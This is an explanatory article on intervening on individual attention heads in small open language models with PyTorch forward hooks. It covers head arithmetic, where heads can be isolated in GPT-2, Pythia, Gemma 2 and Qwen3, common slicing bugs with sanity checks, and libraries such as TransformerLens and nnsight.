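# Intervening on attention heads in small transformer language models with forward hooks

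## Attention heads in a small language model

An attention head is one of the parallel units that a transformer uses to move information from one place in a text to another. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and even a very small one has dozens of heads. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read a single head's output, delete or replace it, and see whether the model's prediction changes, in order to find out which parts of the model produce a given behaviour. They usually do this with a forward hook, a function that PyTorch (the software library in which most such models run) calls while the model is running. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

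### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI released GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 at once, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, because each of its 13 words is common enough to have its own token and the comma is also a token.

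For each token, the model looks up a vector whose length is the model's width (768 in GPT-2 small). GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer, which carries information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

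*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix to get its input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back in. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes the opposite.

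After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The logits at the last position are the model's prediction of the next token.

### What one head computes

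Take a head of size $d_h$ in a model of width $d$, and let $x_i$ be the normalised residual stream at position $i$, written as a row of $d$ numbers. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices, each with $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

(GPT-2 also adds a bias to each of these.) The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps scores from growing with the size of the head:

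$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Next comes the causal mask. The model sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position can draw on tokens to its right. Otherwise, predicting the next token in training would only mean looking it up. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

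With three visible tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head output, usually written $z$, is the average of the value vectors under these weights, and a last matrix $W_O$, with $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns, turns it back into a vector as wide as the residual stream:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues observe that the two halves of this computation can be analyzed separately. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, while values and the output matrix determine what it carries over from a position, whatever the attention weight. Multiplying $W_V$ and $W_O$ gives a single matrix from the residual stream to itself. In GPT-2 small that matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because the head has size 64, so a single head moves only a fairly small part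 of what is in the stream.

The details of attention vary between models. The open model families Pythia, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 encode position by rotating the queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector before the first layer. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on that family, also describes capping each attention score $s$ with $50 \tanh(s/50)$ and limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens in every other layer. The 4,096-token limit makes no difference on a 14-token prompt.

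### A layer's output as a sum over its heads

The code of a real model hides the last step of each head. The model places the head outputs side by side in one long vector, multiplies that by a single large matrix, the output projection, and adds a bias. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same computation as running the heads separately. Cut the output projection into blocks of $d_h$ rows, one block per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

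$$[z^1, z^2, \dots, z^H]\, W_O + b \;=\; z^1 W_O^1 + z^2 W_O^2 + \dots + z^H W_O^H + b$$

An example small enough to work by hand has two heads of size 1, a model width of 2 and no bias. At one position, the first head outputs 3 and the second outputs 1, so $z = (3, 1)$. The rows of the output projection are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

- The first head writes 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3).
- The second head writes 1 × (1, −1) = (1, −1).
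- The layer adds (4, 2) to the residual stream.

Ordinary matrix multiplication gives the same answer: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 for the first entry and 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2 for the second. If we set the first head's output to 0, the layer adds only the second head's part, (1, −1), which is unchanged. It makes sense to speak of removing one head because the parts are independent in this way. Programmers keep the side-by-side version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

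The bias $b$ doesn't belong to any head, so removing every head leaves it in place. GPT-2 has this bias, but the Hugging Face configuration file for Qwen3-1.7B turns attention biases off.

Gemma 2 applies a second normalisation to the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. (A learned factor then rescales each entry, which can be ignored here.) In the toy case, the total (4, 2) has a root mean square of about 3.16, so the second head's contribution to the stream is roughly (0.32, −0.32). Deleting the first head changes the total to (1, −1), whose root mean square is 1. The second head's contribution is then (1, −1), about three times as large, even though the head's own output hasn't changed. The output projection's result is still a sum over heads, but removing a head from Gemma-2-2b also rescales everything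 else its attention layer writes to the stream, which does not happen in GPT-2.

### Numbering and counting heads

Researchers label each head as layer.head, counting both from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, labeled 0.0 to 11.11.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Key/value heads per layer | Head size | Heads × head size | Width | Heads in total |
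|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 768 | 144 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 512 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 768 | 144 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | 8 | 4 | 256 | 2,048 | 2,304 | 208 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 448 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 448 |

The GPT-2 row follows the defaults in Hugging Face's documentation. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the layers, heads and widths of both Pythia models, and for the 70M model, the configuration file on Hugging Face agrees with *Pythia-70M*, the model card from EleutherAI, the research group that trained the suite. The Gemma row comes from DeepMind's report. The Qwen3-0.6B numbers come from the model's configuration, as reported in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a paper on how models store earlier text. Alibaba's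 *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same layers and heads. The last row comes from the published configuration file.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the number of heads times the head size equals the model's width, so a lot of code computes the head size by dividing the width by the number of heads. This gives the wrong size for some newer models. For Qwen3-0.6B, the division gives 1,024 / 16 = 64, but the head size is 128. A script that splits the concatenated head outputs into pieces of 64 would take half a head each time, probably without an error message. For Gemma-2-2b, the division gives 288, but the head size is 256, so most of the pieces would span two heads. The division gives the correct size for Qwen3-1.7B, so someone who tests only on that model could easily miss the mistake. It is safer to read the head size from the configuration file when the file states one.

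### Grouped-query attention

The table has a separate column for key/value heads because Gemma 2 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention. *GQA* (2023) introduced this design, which divides a layer's query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. Ordinary multi-head attention, as in GPT-2, is the special case where each group has one query head, and multi-query attention is the case where a single group contains all of them.

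Sharing keys and values between heads makes text generation faster and saves memory. A model generating text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and fewer key and value heads make that cache smaller. Sharing seems to reduce quality very little. DeepMind's team trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model both ways, and its average score over four benchmarks was 50.3 with separate keys and values and 50.8 with shared ones. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on mixing types of attention within a layer, describes grouped-query attention as the predominant design in modern language models. *Positions Are Not Facts* tabulates the architectures of 19 models, 17 of which use it.

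In Gemma-2-2b, heads 8.0 and 8.1 are in the same group, so they share $W_K$ and $W_V$ and have the same key and value vectors at every position. Each head has its own queries, and so its own scores and attention weights, as well as its own output $z$ and its own block of the output projection. *TransMLA* (2025), which compares such designs mathematically, writes the layer's output as a sum over all the query heads, as in the multi-head case. "Head" without qualification therefore means a query head, and the last column of the table gives the number of query heads.

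Changing a value vector therefore changes every head in its group, while changing $z$ changes only one head. Each group has two heads in Qwen3-0.6B and seven in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly older model with 14 query heads and 2 key/value heads per layer.

Some recent small models depart further from the formulas above. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-2B as including Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers keep a running summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over earlier tokens, so they have no attention weights to inspect.

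### The running example and the logit difference

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. The first clause names two people and the second repeats one of them as the giver, so the next word should be the other name, "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. A person could solve it mechanically by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random single-token names, places and objects.

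To measure how well the model does, they used the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong token. On this prompt:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

The second equality holds because the two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. A positive value means the model assigns Mary the higher probability. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

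Much of what a model does at the end of this prompt makes any name more likely, which raises both logits about equally. Subtracting one logit from the other removes this shared increase and leaves the part that affects the choice between the two people.

The logit difference also omits information one might want. In the same experiment, the correct name had an average probability of only 49%, with the rest going to other tokens, including "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of the same task on GPT-2 small, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap between that and 99.3% is probably due to scoring, since ranking "Mary" first among 50,257 tokens is harder than ranking it above "John". An intervention that damages the model so badly that it predicts "the" with near certainty can leave the logit difference unchanged. A rise in the difference also doesn't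 show whether the logit for "Mary" went up or the logit for "John" went down.

Logit differences are also not quite comparable across models. Gemma 2, for example, passes its final logits through $30 \tanh(x/30)$, which turns raw scores of 25 and 20 into about 20.5 and 17.5, shrinking the gap from 5 to about 3.

### Observing a head and intervening on it

If a head puts most of its attention weight at the final "to" on "Mary", that is a good clue that it copies the name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues found heads with an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and guessed that they copy names in this way. But an attention weight only gives a value vector's share of the mixture. The head might be carrying over something about "Mary" other than the name, such as its position near the start of the sentence, or nothing that any later layer uses.

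Also looking at the head's output helps, but only to a limited extent. The two heads in the earlier example wrote (3, 3) and (1, −1). If these vectors reach the unembedding without further change, and (1, −1) is the direction that separates Mary from John, then each head's contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of its output with that direction. This is 3 − 3 = 0 for the first head and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second. The first head therefore has no direct effect on the choice of name, even though its output is much larger. It may still have an indirect effect if its output causes a head in a later layer to attend to a different word.

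To measure a head's effect, the researcher changes its output, lets the model recompute every later layer, and compares the logit difference before and after. This provides causal evidence, which inspecting weights or activations alone cannot. The result holds only for that head on that set of prompts, and it depends on the value the researcher used to replace the original output. Most disputes about evidence on heads concern the choice of replacement value or how well the result generalizes to other prompts.

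### Why small open models

Intervening on a model requires access to its weights and running code. This rules out closed models, because commercial services normally return only text, perhaps with a few token probabilities. Among open models, small ones are easier to study because there are fewer interventions to try. Testing every head of GPT-2 small once takes 144 extra runs on short prompts, and the model fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

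Another reason to study small models is methodological: researchers can start with the simplest possible models and work upwards, as Elhage and colleagues did. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They expected their framework to remain "at least partially relevant" for larger models, a modest claim that still seems about right.

Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models for research of this kind. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public data in the same order, then trained all eight again on a copy of the data with near-duplicates removed. They released 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can follow a single head through training and see when it develops its final function.

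GPT-2 small now appeals to researchers partly because existing studies and tools already use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives comparability with the existing literature on circuits as one reason for choosing the indirect-object task, and each new study adds to that literature. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's internal activations, loads GPT-2 small in its quick-start example, although version 3.0 supports more than 9,000 models. Neuronpedia, a website with interpretability tools for open models, covers GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M as well as the much newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

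GPT-2 small is an old design, and even models of the same size differ from it in ways that matter for experiments. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers of 12 heads and a width of 768, but in each of its layers, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention, and its input includes the heads' output. An edit to head 3.5 in GPT-2 small can therefore affect the MLP in layer 3, while in Pythia-160M it can't affect any MLP before layer 4.

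## Forward hooks and how they reach a single head

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, objects that hold weights and have a `forward` function that turns an input into an output. GPT-2 small is one module, each of its 12 layers is a module inside it, and each layer contains smaller modules for attention, the MLP and the individual weight matrices. A hook attaches to one of these modules and can read or replace its input or output, but it can't reach the steps in between. Common open models have no separate module for each head, so a hook can reach a single head only through a module whose input or output keeps the heads separate.

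### What PyTorch does when it calls a module

A model's code runs a module by writing `module(x)`, which calls a method named `__call__` that all modules share. The developers of PyTorch explain on the project's forum that hooks depend on this detour, because `__call__` runs the hooks and `forward` contains only the model's own computation. The steps are:

1. `__call__` passes the input to each forward pre-hook. If a pre-hook returns a value, that value replaces the input.
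2. `__call__` runs `forward` on the input.
3. `__call__` passes the input and the output to each forward hook. If a forward hook returns a value, that value replaces the output.

A hook that returns nothing leaves the run unchanged. This suits hooks that only record, but if someone computes a new tensor and forgets the `return` line, the run ignores the new tensor without any warning.

DeepTab's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* reproduces the code of `__call__`, which runs a module's hooks in the order they were registered and passes each one the value the previous one left. Registering a hook with `prepend=True` puts it at the front. A module without hooks goes straight to `forward`, so hooking one layer adds almost no overhead to the others. Calling `module.forward(x)` instead of `module(x)` skips that module's hooks.

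By default, hooks receive only positional arguments. In Llama-style models from Hugging Face, each layer passes the attention module its input by name (`hidden_states=...`), so a pre-hook on that module receives an empty tuple unless the researcher registers it with `with_kwargs=True`. A pre-hook registered this way must return both the positional and the named arguments if it changes anything.

Registering a hook returns a handle, and `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. Until then, it runs on every call.

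PyTorch also has global hooks, which run on every module before the module's own hooks. According to the documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, they are only for debugging and profiling. A global hook that prints each module's class and output shape is a quick way to explore an unfamiliar model.

### The input of the output projection

Inside the attention module, ordinary code computes the attention weights, averages the value vectors and concatenates the head outputs, then calls another module, the output projection. The input of that module is therefore the only place where a hook can access every head output $z$ before the heads mix. A pre-hook there receives a tensor with one row of (heads × head size) numbers for each position in each prompt. Counting from 0, head $h$ occupies entries $h \, d_h$ to $(h+1) \, d_h - 1$ of each row. For head 9.6 in GPT-2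 small, these are entries 384 to 447 in layer 9.

The output projection has a different name in each model family:

| Family | Output projection of layer `i` | Queries, keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[i].attn.c_proj` | one module, `c_attn` |
| Pythia | `model.gpt_neox.layers[i].attention.dense` | one module, `query_key_value` |
| Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 2 | `model.model.layers[i].self_attn.o_proj` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |

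An older release of Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* includes a function that permanently deletes heads. It removes a head's entries from the input side of `c_proj` and leaves the output side whole, which confirms that the heads are found at the input to `c_proj`.

In a Llama-style model with grouped-query attention, a hook that edits the value projection's output instead will change every head in the group. Each group in Llama-3.2-1B has four heads, since the module tree printed in the tutorial notebook *Activation Patching* shows a `q_proj` with 2,048 outputs and a `v_proj` with 512. The `o_proj` has 2,048 inputs, so each query head still has its own entries there.

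### Saving and replacing one head's output

The following code saves the output of head 9.6 on one prompt and puts it into a run on another.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2").eval()
proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj      # layer 9
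cols = slice(6 * 64, 7 * 64)                   # head 6, head size 64
saved = {}

def save(module, args):
    saved["z"] = args[0][..., cols].clone()

def replace(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[..., cols] = saved["z"]
    return (z,)

def run(text, hook):
    handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt")).logits[0, -1]
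    finally:
        handle.remove()

run("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", save)
logits = run("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replace)
mary, john = (tok.encode(name)[-1] for name in (" Mary", " John"))
print((logits[mary] - logits[john]).item())
```

The first call runs the model on a sentence in which Mary is the giver, so the right answer is "John". During this run, `save` copies the head's 64 numbers at all 14 positions. The second call runs the usual sentence with those numbers in place of the head's own. Both sentences have 14 tokens, so the positions line up. The last line prints the logit difference, which the researcher would compare with the value from an unedited run.

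Small changes to the code give other interventions. Writing `z[..., cols] = 0` switches the head off, and `z[:, -1, cols] = saved["z"][:, -1]` replaces its output with the saved output only at the final "to". To use another model, the researcher has to change the model's name, the path to the output projection and the head size.

### Slicing after the projection

The most common error is to hook the attention module's output and slice it to isolate a head. In GPT-2 small, each slice of that output mixes contributions from all 12 heads. The code still runs because the output, like the concatenated head outputs, is a vector of 768 numbers that divides into 12 pieces of 64.

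In the two-head toy example from the previous section, the layer adds (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2) to the residual stream, and removing the first head leaves (1, −1). Slicing after the projection sets the first entry of (4, 2) to 0 and gives (0, 2) instead. This deletes the second head's 1 from the first entry and keeps the first head's 3 in the second entry.

In general, entry $m$ of the layer's output is

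$$\text{output}_m = \sum_{h} \sum_{r} z^h_r \,(W_O^h)_{rm} + b_m$$

where $r$ runs over the entries of one head's output. The sum over $h$ includes every head, whichever $m$ one picks. Zeroing 64 entries of the output is a real intervention, and it may well change the logit difference, but it is an intervention on 64 coordinates of what the layer writes. A heat map of such "heads" would have strong and weak cells like any other, and nothing in it would look wrong.

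The appendix of *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes this procedure. The paper studies how Qwen3 models follow instructions with and without a written reasoning trace, and patches activations between the two modes in four models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. According to the appendix, per-head patches, "when used", cut the attention output into blocks of the head size after the projection, and the head index refers to that space. Using these blocks to isolate a head is the error just described. It doesn't affect the paper's reported results, including the finding that attention patches and MLP patches restore the lost behaviour about equally often (within 1.2 percentage points). Every patching figure comes from replacing the whole output of an attention layer, an MLP or a full layer, and the mixing of heads doesn't matter when the whole attention output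 is replaced.

Qwen3-0.6B shows most clearly that the blocks can't be heads. Its width is 1,024 and its head size is 128, which makes 8 blocks, but it has 16 heads. For heads 0 to 7, a script that slices after the projection edits a mixture of all 16 heads. For heads 8 to 15, the slice starts past the end of the vector, so PyTorch returns an empty slice without raising an error. Editing it does nothing, and half the heads in every layer appear to have exactly zero effect. Gemma-2-2b has the opposite mismatch, with 9 blocks for 8 heads. In GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model Senthil Kumar patched, the number of blocks equals the number of heads, so there is no mismatch to reveal the mistake.

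### Other traps in real models

Attention modules in Hugging Face models return a tuple containing the output vectors and the attention weights (or `None` in place of the weights). A forward hook that returns only a tensor breaks the code that unpacks the tuple. Whole layers return a tuple in some releases of the library and a bare tensor in others. The code in *Activation Patching* uses `output[0]` to get the residual stream out of a tuple, but on a bare tensor this selects the first prompt in the batch. Another reason to prefer the output projection is that it takes one tensor and returns one tensor.

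GPT-2 and Pythia each compute queries, keys and values with one large matrix, but they order the results differently. GPT-2's `c_attn` puts all the queries first, then all the keys, then all the values. The head-deletion code for GPT-2 therefore removes three ranges per head, one at the head's position and two more offset from it by the model's width and twice that width. Pythia's `query_key_value` goes head by head, with head 0's query, key and value followed by head 1's. The definition of `query_key_value` in Hugging Face's *PonderingPythia-1.4B / modeling_gpt_neox.py*, the code of a model built on Pythia, doesn't show this order because it only sets the matrix's size. The matrix produces 2,304 numbers per position in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so a script written for one will run on the other but edit the wrong entries. For example, entries 64 to 127 are head 1's query in GPT-2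 small and head 0's key in Pythia-160M.

Editing a tensor in place is risky because other code may hold the same tensor. A Llama-style layer, for example, saves its input to add back later and passes the same tensor to a normalisation module. If a pre-hook on that module edits the tensor in place, it changes the residual stream as well as the attention layer's input, whereas returning a modified copy changes only the attention layer's input. Saved values can also change, because a slice taken without `.clone()` is a view of the original memory. If a second hook then zeros the head in place, the saved output becomes zero too. The code above copies in both hooks for this reason.

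A hook left attached by accident will affect every later run, including the baseline. This happens easily in notebooks, when a cell fails before removing its hook or someone runs the same cell twice. A duplicate hook makes no difference if it zeros a head, but two hooks that each halve a head's output leave only a quarter of it. Putting the removal in a `finally` block, as above, ensures that the hook is removed even if the cell fails. Rerunning the unedited prompt now and then also helps, because a change in its logit difference can reveal a leftover hook.

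If a hook defined inside a loop over heads refers to the loop variable `head`, Python looks up that variable when the hook runs. A script that registers all 12 hooks before running the model will therefore apply every hook to head 11.

Compiling the model with `torch.compile` makes it faster but can interfere with hooks. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that the compiler includes hooks already on the modules but by default doesn't check whether they change later. Hooks added after compilation may have no effect, and removed ones may stay active. Changing the `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` setting restores the check but makes the model somewhat slower. For a model as small as GPT-2, it is easier not to compile.

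Attention weights are harder to reach than head outputs. Hugging Face models normally use fused kernels, which compute the softmax and the weighted average in one operation and never store the full table of weights, so a hook has nothing to read. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the plain implementation, which does compute the table. However, the attention module uses the weights to compute $z$ before returning them, so a forward hook that changes the returned weights has no effect on the prediction. In GPT-2, the eager code passes the weights through a dropout module before using them, and a forward hook on that module can replace them. Interventions on $z$ work with any kernel, since $z$ always goes through the output projection.

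### Hooks while the model generates text

Measuring a logit difference takes one pass over the prompt, but generating an answer takes many, and the key-value cache changes what a hook receives after the first. In the first pass, the model processes the whole prompt and stores every layer's keys and values. In each later pass, it processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. With a 14-token prompt, a hook on the output projection therefore receives tensors with sequence lengths of 14, 1, 1 and so on.

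The `replace` hook above would stop with an error in the second pass, because 14 saved positions don't fit into one. Other hooks carry on and do something their author may not have intended:

- A hook that zeros the head keeps it off for the whole answer as well as for the prompt.
- A hook that edits position −1 changes the last prompt token in the first pass and then every new token in turn.
- A recording hook overwrites its saved value at each step, so that only a single position remains at the end. If `replace` then inserts this value into a new prompt, PyTorch copies it to all 14 positions without an error.

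Senthil Kumar's hook edits only the pass over the prompt and skips any call whose input is one token long. Otherwise, according to the appendix, the hook would apply the saved prompt activations to each generated token. This simple length check works for chat prompts, which are always longer than one token. A hook that counts its calls would also handle a one-token prompt.

A hook that edits activations only while the model processes the prompt can still affect the entire answer. If the hook changes head 9.6 during this first pass, the keys and values of layer 9 stay the same, because the model computes them before the head writes to the residual stream. Layers 10 and 11 compute their keys and values from the altered residual stream, and these stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. Head 9.6 runs normally on the new tokens. As Senthil Kumar notes, such a patch can restore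 information that the model encoded while processing the prompt, but not computation that happens during the reasoning trace.

With the cache off (`use_cache=False`), the model reprocesses the full text at each step, so the lengths are 14, 15, 16 and so on. This makes positions easier to track but generation slower.

### Three checks on the code

Most of these mistakes produce plausible numbers, so it is worth testing the code on cases where the right answer is known in advance.

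A researcher can test a hook by saving a head's output on a prompt, inserting it into a second run on the same prompt, and comparing the logits with those of an unedited run. The two sets of logits should be identical. If they differ, it is probably because the hook is changing the number format, the hook is writing to the wrong positions, or an earlier hook is still attached.

Another is to add up the heads. What they write, plus the bias, should equal the layer's output, apart from rounding error. A forward hook on the projection receives both its input and its output, so one short function is enough:

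```python
def check_sum(module, args, out):
    z, W = args[0], module.weight       # for nn.Linear: module.weight.T
    assert z.shape[-1] == 12 * 64       # heads × head size
    parts = [z[..., i:i + 64] @ W[i:i + 64] for i in range(0, 768, 64)]
    print((sum(parts) + module.bias - out).abs().max())
```

The comment about `nn.Linear` is there because GPT-2 stores this matrix with the input dimension first, while Pythia and Llama-style models store it with the output dimension first. Qwen3's projections have no bias, so the last line must omit the bias for that model.

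The remaining test checks that replacing the outputs of all heads in layer 9 with those from another prompt gives the same logits as replacing the layer's whole attention output with that prompt's. This also holds in Gemma 2, because its extra normalisation comes after the output projection and receives the same vector either way.

None of the three checks is enough alone, and the slicing error passes two of them. Putting a slice of any vector back where it came from changes nothing, and replacing every slice of the layer's output replaces the whole output, whether or not the slices are heads. Only the sum check exposes the error, and only if the researcher applies it to the same tensor that the experiment slices. In the toy example, treating the slices 4 and 2 as head outputs gives 4 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (6, 2), but the layer's output is (4, 2).

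| Mistake | Run patched with itself | Sum over heads | All heads against the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing after the projection (GPT-2 small) | passes | fails | passes |
| Head size 64 instead of 128 (Qwen3-0.6B, 16 slices) | passes | fails | fails |
| Head size 288 instead of 256 (Gemma-2-2b, 8 slices) | passes | passes | passes |
| Replacement hook never runs | passes | passes | fails |

In the Gemma row, eight slices of 288 would need 2,304 numbers, but the head outputs have only 2,048, so PyTorch shortens the last slice without raising an error. The slices then cover every number exactly once, and all three tests pass even though none of the slices is a head. The first seven each include numbers from two heads, and the last contains only part of one. The `assert` line in the code above guards against this by comparing the number of heads times the head size with the actual length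 of the vector.

### What the libraries add

According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library places named modules that pass their input through unchanged at points of interest in the model and attaches ordinary PyTorch forward hooks to them. A researcher can then refer to a point by name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`, instead of searching the module tree. In the documentation's example, the tensor at that point has a separate axis for heads, so `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0` switches off head 5.3 without calculating which slice of the tensor belongs to it. The function `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after one pass, and `run_with_cache` returns all the activations from a run, or a chosen subset if memory is short. The user has to manually remove hooks added with `add_hook`.

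Versions of TransformerLens before April 2026 rebuilt each supported model in the library's own transformer code, so any difference from the original could cause bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduces TransformerBridge, which keeps the native Hugging Face model and places named hook points around its parts. The old class, HookedTransformer, still works in the 3.x releases, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

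By default, HookedTransformer rewrote the weights while loading them, for instance by merging each normalisation's scale factors into the next matrix. These rewrites keep the model's probabilities the same but change its internal activations, which can change the numbers in experiments. TransformerBridge loads the weights unmodified, and users must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the old behaviour. The TransformerLens migration guide lists the steps, one of which, `fold_value_biases`, changes what it means to switch off a head.

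Attention weights sum to 1, so a bias on the value vectors adds the same constant to $z$ at every position. Folding removes this constant from $z$ and adds its effect to the output bias, which belongs to no head. Suppose a value bias contributes 1 of the 3 in the toy example's first head. Without folding, zeroing the head leaves (1, −1). With folding, the head output is 2, the output bias is (1, 1), and zeroing the head leaves (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). Both are reasonable definitions of removing a head, but results from the two settings aren't comparable. Patching between two prompts avoids the problem because the constant is the same in both. Models without these biases, such as Qwen3, also avoid it.

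Hook names also changed to a convention that uses `hook_in` and `hook_out` throughout. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`, though the old names still work as aliases. In HookedTransformer, `attn.hook_result` held each head's contribution after the output projection, with one axis for heads and one for the model's width. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* now lists it as an alias for a tensor of batch, position and width, with no head axis. Old code that writes `result[:, :, 6, :]` will stop with an error. The shorter `result[:, :, 6] = 0`, which once removed head 6, now zeros a single coordinate of the layer's output, so upgrading can reintroduce the slicing error.

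The same page lists the input of the output projection as `blocks.{i}.attn.o.hook_in`, usually without a head axis, so the researcher has to slice it as with bare hooks. It also describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as both the attention layer's output and the residual stream after attention. These descriptions can't both be right, because the residual stream also includes everything that earlier layers added. The researcher can settle such questions in a minute by printing the tensor's shape and comparing its values with those from a bare hook.

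TransformerLens saves the most work when you edit attention weights. It has hook points for the scores before the softmax and the weights after it, and the bridge uses the edited weights in the rest of the computation. Bare hooks have no equivalent that works across model families.

nnsight takes another approach and does away with hook functions. The user opens a block with `with model.trace(prompt):` and writes reads and assignments inside it as if the activations were already there. *Activation Patching* uses it on Llama-3.2-1B to find out where the model stores the information that Albert Einstein shares a profession with Isaac Newton. It saves each layer's residual stream on the clean prompt with `.save()`. Then it reruns the corrupted prompt, with Taylor Swift in Einstein's place, once for every layer and position, and assigns one saved vector each time. There are no handles to remove,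 because an edit lasts only as long as its block. Module names are those of the Hugging Face model, so a single head is again a slice of the output projection's input, and the slicing error is as easy to make as with bare hooks. nnsight can also send the same code to a shared server that hosts models too large for the user's machine.

pyvene, a library from researchers at Stanford, describes an intervention as data: a configuration states the layer, the component, the positions and the kind of change. Researchers can save such a configuration and publish it with a model, and the change itself can have trainable parameters, for experiments that search for the direction in which a model stores some fact. Individual heads are among the components it can address, in the model families for which it has a mapping.

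Bare hooks remain a sensible choice for experiments on a few heads. Senthil Kumar used them instead of TransformerLens or nnsight so that the same code would run on any Llama-style model from Hugging Face without rewriting the model. That reason is weaker now that TransformerBridge also wraps the Hugging Face model. But with bare hooks, the whole intervention still fits on one screen, and the researcher works with the tensor directly, without aliases or weight processing.

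## Evidence from attention patterns and weights

Researchers can learn a good deal about a head without intervening on it. A single forward pass over a text gives every head's attention weights, and the weight matrices can be examined without running the model. Gathering this evidence takes much less compute than intervening on each head in turn, so researchers often use it to decide where to intervene. It also helps them interpret the results, because they can't tell from a drop in the logit difference alone what the head was doing.

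### Scoring heads by where they attend

In the text "fox lamp rain fox lamp rain", a previous-token head at the second "fox" attends to the "rain" just before it. A duplicate-token head attends to the first "fox". An induction head attends to the first "lamp", which came after "fox" last time and is therefore a good guess for what comes next. A head's score for each type is its average attention weight on the corresponding token.

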